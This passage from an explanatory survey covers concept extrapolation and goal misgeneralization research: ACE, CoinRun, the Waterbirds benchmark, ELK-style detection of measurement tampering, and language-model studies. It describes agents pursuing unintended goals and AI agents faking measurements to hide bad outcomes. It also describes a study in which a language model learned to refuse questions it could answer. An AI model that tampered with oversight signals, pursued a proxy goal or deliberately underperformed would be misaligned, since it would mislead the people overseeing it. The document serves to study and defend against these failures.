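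A score of 75% on HappyFaces is little evidence that a method has learned both concepts. If both classifiers read the word and ignore the face, the word classifier is always right and the expression classifier is right on half of a balanced set, for an average of 75%. Aligned AI reported that its unpublished method did better than DivDis at low mix rates, while DivDis worked best near 50%. A reader who wanted to run a hackathon on the benchmark proposed a mix rate of 10%, with Aligned AI's 0.92 as the score to beat.

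Another reader thought this was really a clustering task. One could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by appearance, then use the labels to identify the smiling "HAPPY" group and the unsmiling "SAD" group. There are then two ways to assign the remaining groups, which give the two classifiers. The reader didn't expect this crude method to win, because the sorting ignores the labels, but thought a specialised clustering algorithm might do well.

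Aligned AI replied in a related exchange about whether entrants could cheat by cropping out the text. A commenter pointed out that someone buying a safety product would want it to use such knowledge. The company said it had intended HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring after deployment. Engineers who knew the problem would train and watch the main system, and the new method would alert them when features that had occurred together unexpectedly stopped doing so. That explains why the algorithm shouldn't know the features in advance, but it doesn't show that the task is more than clustering. The clustering recipe also needs the images to form four tidy groups, which real images may not do.

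### How ACE works

Aligned AI's method became ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, had already applied it to a game when the full account for image and text classifiers appeared in September 2025. ACE doesn't need to know the mix rate, only a lower bound on it. With two classifiers, it works like this:

1. Train both classifiers to predict the labels on a batch of labelled images.
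2. For each image in an unlabelled batch, calculate how likely the classifiers are to disagree in each direction.
3. Pick the images with the highest probabilities. The lower bound determines how many.
4. Train the classifiers to disagree confidently about those images, and put no pressure on them to disagree about the rest.
5. Repeat with new batches, raising the bound gradually from zero.

Take a batch of 100 unlabelled faces and a lower bound of 0.1. ACE looks for 10 conflicts, 5 in each direction. Write 1 for "happy" and 0 for "sad", so that (0,1) means that the first classifier answers "sad" and the second "happy". Suppose that for one face the classifiers give "happy" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7. Then:

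- (0,1) has probability (1 − 0.4) × 0.7 = 0.42.
- (1,0) has probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.12.

If 0.42 is among the five highest values for (0,1), ACE pushes the first classifier's output towards 0 and the second's towards 1. The loss for this face is −(ln 0.6 + ln 0.7), or about 0.87, and it shrinks to zero as the outputs approach those targets. If the face is not in the top five for either (0,1) or (1,0), ACE doesn't push its outputs. The outputs change by the next round, so the ranking changes too.

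ACE therefore trains on its own guesses, which can reinforce early mistakes. Raising the bound gradually gives the classifiers time to improve before they have to disagree about many images. This made a large difference when the bound was 0.5 and real conflicts were rare.

A lower bound is a weaker assumption than an exact rate. If 30 of the 100 faces are real conflicts, with at least 5 in each direction, the right pair of classifiers can fill all 10 places correctly and have no loss. If only 4 faces are real conflicts, ACE forces the classifiers to disagree about at least 6 faces on which the two concepts agree. Daniels and colleagues proved that the right pair achieves the lowest possible loss as long as the bound in each direction isn't too high. They didn't prove that it is the only pair that does. They point out that the right classifier also achieves the lowest possible loss in ordinary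 training, which often finds the wrong concept.

The two directions can also differ greatly in frequency. In a data set of celebrity photographs where the concepts are hair colour and gender, one kind of conflict makes up about 49% of the images and the other about 1%, so asking for 5% of each would already break the assumption. For such data sets, Daniels and colleagues pooled the two directions, and found that this choice greatly affected accuracy.

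### Birds and backgrounds

On six data sets with a complete spurious correlation, ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its lower bound was correct and fairly close to the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues also tested an easier case, Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from waterbirds. Most of the labelled waterbirds appear on water and most land birds on land, but there are some exceptions. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the variation between runs:

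| Method | Bird type, average | Bird type, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. ACE's lead over DivDis on bird type is small compared with the variation between runs. The background column is more informative, because concept extrapolation is supposed to recover both concepts, and only ACE with a bound of 0.5 recovered both well. D-BAT's poor result is partly due to the set-up. Its average on bird type rose to 89.6% when the researchers supplied separate background labels.

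The table also shows that lowering the bound from 0.5 to 0.1 on Waterbirds reduced accuracy on the worst group by 17 points. About half of the unlabelled images are conflicts, so a bound of 0.1 is true but very loose. Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to the bound as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. They suggest trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't make the loss on held-out data much worse. That worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real ones, but they decided how much worse was too much using the true mix rates and test results, which wouldn't be available for a new problem.

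The other limitation is that disagreement doesn't guarantee a meaningful concept. Two classifiers can fit every label and still disagree because one responds to an unrelated feature of the new images. If the desert photographs came from a different camera, for instance, one classifier might learn to change its answer whenever it detected that camera. A person shown the disputed images might notice this, but would still have no classifier for the intended concept.

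### Diamonds and cameras

Aligned AI hoped the same method would help with the harder problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what its sensors will show. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model may have worked out that this will happen, but it would still predict camera images in which all is well.

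The standard example is a diamond in a vault. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is about how to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will really stay there from those where it predicts that someone will make it look that way, perhaps with a fake. In concept extrapolation terms, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the cameras show a diamond in the vault" are two candidate concepts that fit the same data as long as nobody interferes.

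If Armstrong is right that the intended meaning ranks not far below the recorded signal, a model that understands the world should be able to generate the candidate about the diamond itself. But the concept "in the vault" may also need extending. A forum contributor imagined an intruder replacing things with their atomic mirror images. A mirror-image diamond would have everything people value in a diamond, but a mirror-image dog would look healthy after an operation and die a few days later, so "is the dog healthy?" would need a more careful answer.

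Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on an existing benchmark for detecting measurement tampering. The benchmark's trusted examples have accurate measurements. In the untrusted examples, an agent may have altered the measurements to hide a bad outcome, and a detector has to tell real successes from faked ones. The researchers used two of the benchmark's data sets, "Diamond in a Vault" and "Generated Stories", with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and averaged the results over eight random seeds.

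Tampering makes the problem easier in one respect, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. The classifiers therefore disagree only when the measurements look fine but the outcome is bad, and ACE can train for that kind of disagreement alone. The classifier that tracks the truth should answer "no" whenever the two disagree, so it can be identified without asking anyone.

The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best method scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored lower on both, though within 0.01 of the best method on the diamonds. On the stories, it scored clearly higher than DivDis and the two baseline methods.

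The best method learns from cases where the untrusted measurements contradict each other, which happens when an agent alters some of them and misses others. ACE didn't use the untrusted measurements at all, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could be useful against an agent skilled enough to avoid such contradictions. That is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it. They also set the lower bound at 0.1 in a benchmark where about 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes, and someone monitoring a real system wouldn't know that figure. The untrusted examples were also harder in general, so the classifiers could have disagreed about difficult cases as well as about tampering.

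The models were small even for 2025, and a good score on these data sets doesn't show that the method would work on a model whose knowledge goes well beyond its overseers'.

Some later related work has a different aim. Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, start from a trained network and search for small adjustments that keep its accuracy but change its predictions. They found varied models for handwritten digits, chest X-rays and everyday objects with less computation than retraining. However, two models can make different mistakes without having learned different concepts.

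Armstrong has moved on to what he calls value generalisation. Its first component is noticing that a situation falls outside the training data in a way that matters for values, and the next is working out which concepts apply. ACE needs a batch of unlabelled examples to find a conflict. When Aligned AI launched HappyFaces, its stated aim was to find one from a single image, or even from an image the system had only predicted. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, posted on 31 August 2026, Armstrong lists solutions to the components among the results he hopes a small, funded team will produce.

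## Choosing the intended goal, in CoinRun and in harder cases

Once a system has several candidate goals, it has to act on the right one. Aligned AI tried this in CoinRun, the platform game from Armstrong's version for reinforcement-learning engineers. An agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end in training, then moved it to random places. Their agent still got past the monsters and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

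### Telling it apart from other failures

Armstrong and colleagues define the failure by comparing behaviour in two sets of levels. Write R for the intended reward, R′ for some other reward, π for what the agent does, and π(R) for the behaviour that would earn the most R. Then:

- In the training levels, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R).
- In the new levels, π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) and π(R) differ.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states in a general lemma that when training can't distinguish the intended goal from a very different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal outside training.

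An agent that gets stuck or wanders has lost capability instead. Langosco and colleagues tested for this difference by calculating whether an agent's path through a small grid looked more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of reactions. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path on which the agent got stuck had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

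A badly written reward causes another failure, in which the agent does something unwanted and still scores highly. The CoinRun agent scores badly by its own training reward, so more training with the same reward can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. By contrast, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that training directly on a faulty reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden one that measured the intended goal.

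In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model misgeneralized or did what its training rewarded. For example, InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would explain how to rob a grocery store. Its labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and its developers guessed that some of them would have scored such answers highly and others poorly.

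"Reach the right-hand end" also oversimplifies what the CoinRun agent learned. The agent has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts reward. The critic predicted the most reward beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times.

It is hard to guess which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared 108 maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Brown and Young could predict many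 of these preferences from an agent's training history, though only for simple agents in simple mazes.

### Aligned AI's experiment

Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent to recover the intended goal without any rewards in the new levels. The experiment went as follows:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which showed it which situations earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps.
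3. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, each of which scored highly on one candidate, and picked the coin. That is one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

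A "prudent" version did not ask the question and instead maximised the average of the two candidates. The researchers compared both versions with a standard agent and a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random, testing on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
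| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The baseline's score measures how often an agent hits the coin by accident. The ACE agent improved on that score by more than four times as much as the standard agent did, and its behaviour also changed in the right way. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

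The word "solving" in the paper's title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, or about 14,000 of them. It may have estimated the reward poorly, or it may have estimated it well and died on the way to the coin. A comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in levels with moved coins would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. If that agent scored 73%, ACE would have recovered nearly all of the performance it could have, but much less if that agent scored 98%. ACE also got extra practice in the new levels and the standard agent did not, so some of ACE's gain could have come from the practice.

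Outsiders also couldn't check how ACE had found the candidates, because the method was still proprietary. Kahn reported in 2023 that a patent was pending, and wrote that ACE tested its candidates against the new data until one fitted. But levels without rewards fit both candidates equally well, and in the experiment a person chose between them. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many levels. The aim was for an agent to find the right goal the first time it encountered an unfamiliar case.

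### When revealing levels are rare

Moving 2% of the coins was enough for Langosco and colleagues, but designers may not know what to move. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a training method that searches for the revealing levels automatically. It uses regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there.

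Suppose a mouse in a maze earns one point for finding cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in one level in a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per level on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret in the unusual level is one point. Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the worst regret, so it gives the mouse more training on levels like that one.

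Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this. In them, α is the share of revealing levels in training, and training stops once the score is within ε of the best possible.

- If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can accept an agent that pursues the wrong goal after deployment. The theorem shows that such an agent exists, not that training will find it.
- If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its score on the true goal is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of the same levels it meets later.

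Real training methods only approximate the second result. With the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels were revealing, while the regret-based methods worked at 1% and some worked below that. The best method worked even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it calculated regret exactly, which would rarely be possible in real applications. When it had to estimate regret in a harder game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

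All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned. In CoinRun, the agent would still have to be rewarded for reaching the coin after someone moved it. Concept extrapolation doesn't need a correct reward there, which matters when nobody has worked out what the reward should be in strange situations. It still needs examples of some of those situations, and someone or something then has to choose the intended goal.

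### Language models

Language models have shown similar failures. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models from three families on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Without the note, the models averaged 72–78% correct, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had the same effect, and telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference.

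Breaking the correlation helped, as it had with the coins. On another set of questions, a model trained with a note that was always right followed the note to a wrong answer 95% of the time, compared with 5% for a model trained with a note that was right only half the time. Jia and Wu suggest moving or removing such notes to test whether a model depends on them. That works if someone can see the note and thinks to check it, whereas concept extrapolation is meant to find the competing features without being told which ones to check.

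It is less clear that these models have goals. Jia and Wu say that following a cue doesn't by itself show an internalised goal. Agents that carry out long tasks are closer to the CoinRun case. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. When it had a choice of two paths, one with a key on it, it picked up the key in 67%. The suggested explanation is that keys usually mean progress in games. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for checking a model's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics, and doesn't show that such checks would catch an agent with the wrong objective over a long task.

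### Asking a person

The question in CoinRun was easy to answer because a picture could show what each candidate goal meant. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a very capable AI might have to choose between concepts too obscure to show anyone. Armstrong replied that asking is a stopgap, which concedes most of the point. On AXRP he suggested that an AI could instead generalise human feedback "in an idealized way", but added that this is itself a form of extrapolation. He also said that feedback is reliable when it points towards a person's real values, which is easy to judge only if one already knows those values.

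An agent also has to know when to ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues gave a CoinRun agent access to an expert trained on levels with moved coins. When the agent was unsure what to do, the expert chose its next move. This raised the agent's scores, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and using a detector for unfamiliar images to decide when to ask did only about as well as asking at random.

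Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate system on the new levels to decide when to ask. When it worked from the game's images, it asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there wasn't one. When it worked from the agent's internal features, it asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). The researchers suspected that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent couldn't have asked about the coin, which supports Armstrong's decision to concentrate on producing candidates. ACE avoided this problem by working from the game's images.

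### Satisfying several candidates at once

If nobody can choose between the candidate goals, an AI might try to do reasonably well on all of them. Armstrong's example is a superintelligence that has learned from videos of happy humans and can't tell whether it should make people happy or make more videos. Suppose it puts x of its 100 units of effort into making people happy, earning one point per unit, and the rest into making videos, earning ten points per unit.

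Adding the two scores gives x + 10(100 − x) = 1,000 − 9x. This is highest at x = 0, so the AI makes nothing but videos. Armstrong's conservative mix adds the logarithms instead:

ln x + ln(10(100 − x)) = ln x + ln 10 + ln(100 − x)

This is highest at x = 50. The ten-to-one advantage has become a constant, ln 10, so the videos can't dominate just because their numbers are bigger. And because the logarithm of x falls without limit as x approaches zero, the best mix always includes some people.

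But half the effort goes into videos that nobody wanted. The result also depends on how one counts candidates. If the first step produces ten slightly different versions of "make videos", and the same effort advances all of them, the best x drops from 50 to about 9. Prudent ACE could use a plain average because each of its candidates gave at most one point per level, so a high score on one couldn't make up for ignoring the other.

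Armstrong thinks such compromises often suit human values, because people tend to get less from each extra unit of a good thing. Nobody knows how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but acting on most people's answers would leave a world with both art and people.

Filan's bank-balance example is a direct problem for mixing the candidate goals, because once the Bitcoin blockchain is long enough, one goal rewards a high balance and the other a low one. Suppose the balance b ranges from 0 to 100, and the goals score it as b and 100 − b. The sum of the scores is always 100, so it doesn't favor any balance. The sum of their logarithms is highest at 50, which is not the best balance under either goal.

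Armstrong answered that the conservative mix was "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it doesn't really work for strictly opposed values. A goal of making paperclips mixes easily with human flourishing, since the world can have more of both, but a goal of causing suffering does not. The reversed candidate therefore has to go before the mixing starts, and he had several ways to get rid of it:

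- *Evidence.* Someone who was going to want a low balance would probably have left traces, such as talk of cashing out or of Bitcoin being evil.
- *Priors.* For every odd candidate that reverses a value there is another that, say, doubles it, and Armstrong expected these to cancel out.
- *Preferences about preferences.* People would tend to say that they didn't want such a reversal.

Filan replied to the second that a value and its reverse average to zero. With a doubled version added, 1, −1 and 2 average to about 0.67, which still favours a high balance. But the result depends on which odd candidates are on the list and how much weight each one gets. Filan said this amounted to having a prior over concepts, and Armstrong suggested basing one on complexity and the general pattern of human values. His method therefore seems to need a prior, even though he criticised Bayesian methods for starting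 from one.

The third reply is stronger, though Armstrong said it needs assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values. He was also willing to hand-code a rule against random reversals and test whether it helped. Such a rule could deal with the bank balance, but programmers can only write rules for bad candidates they have thought of.

### Would a capable AI sort this out by itself?

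*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, a forum post, argues that an AI good enough at science to be an existential danger would cope with these ambiguities. Scientists have to consider rival hypotheses, notice when a model no longer applies, and find efficient experiments to decide between explanations. A comment by the same writer on Aligned AI's results applies this to CoinRun. If such an AI came across a coin in the middle of a level, it would see that "get the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted its experience equally well, and it would try each or ask a human. An AI that couldn't do this would be bad at science, and so less able to improve itself.

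This is plausible as a claim about noticing the ambiguity. But in Aligned AI's experiment, trying each goal wouldn't show which one was intended, because the new levels gave no reward. A person had to provide the answer, and the AI would need a reason to care about it. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level could understand that its designers meant the coin and still pursue its own goal. The post assumes the AI does care, because it covers only value learners, which already try to work out what people prefer and act on it. It predicts doom from a scientifically capable AI with a fixed goal written by humans.

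Langosco and colleagues give people as an example of this. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, and discovering evolution didn't change that.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) set out to build a language model that would refuse questions it could answer. They taught it to respond as one of two characters. Alice answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse, though the questions were identical apart from the mark. Reinforcement learning on A alone raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected Alice, who refused them.

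The argument from science is stronger for an AI that already wants to learn what people prefer. Such an AI would have reason to notice situations where its model of their preferences became unreliable, and to avoid those situations until it had learned more. Armstrong did not know how to build all the necessary skills using only a neural network trained by current methods.
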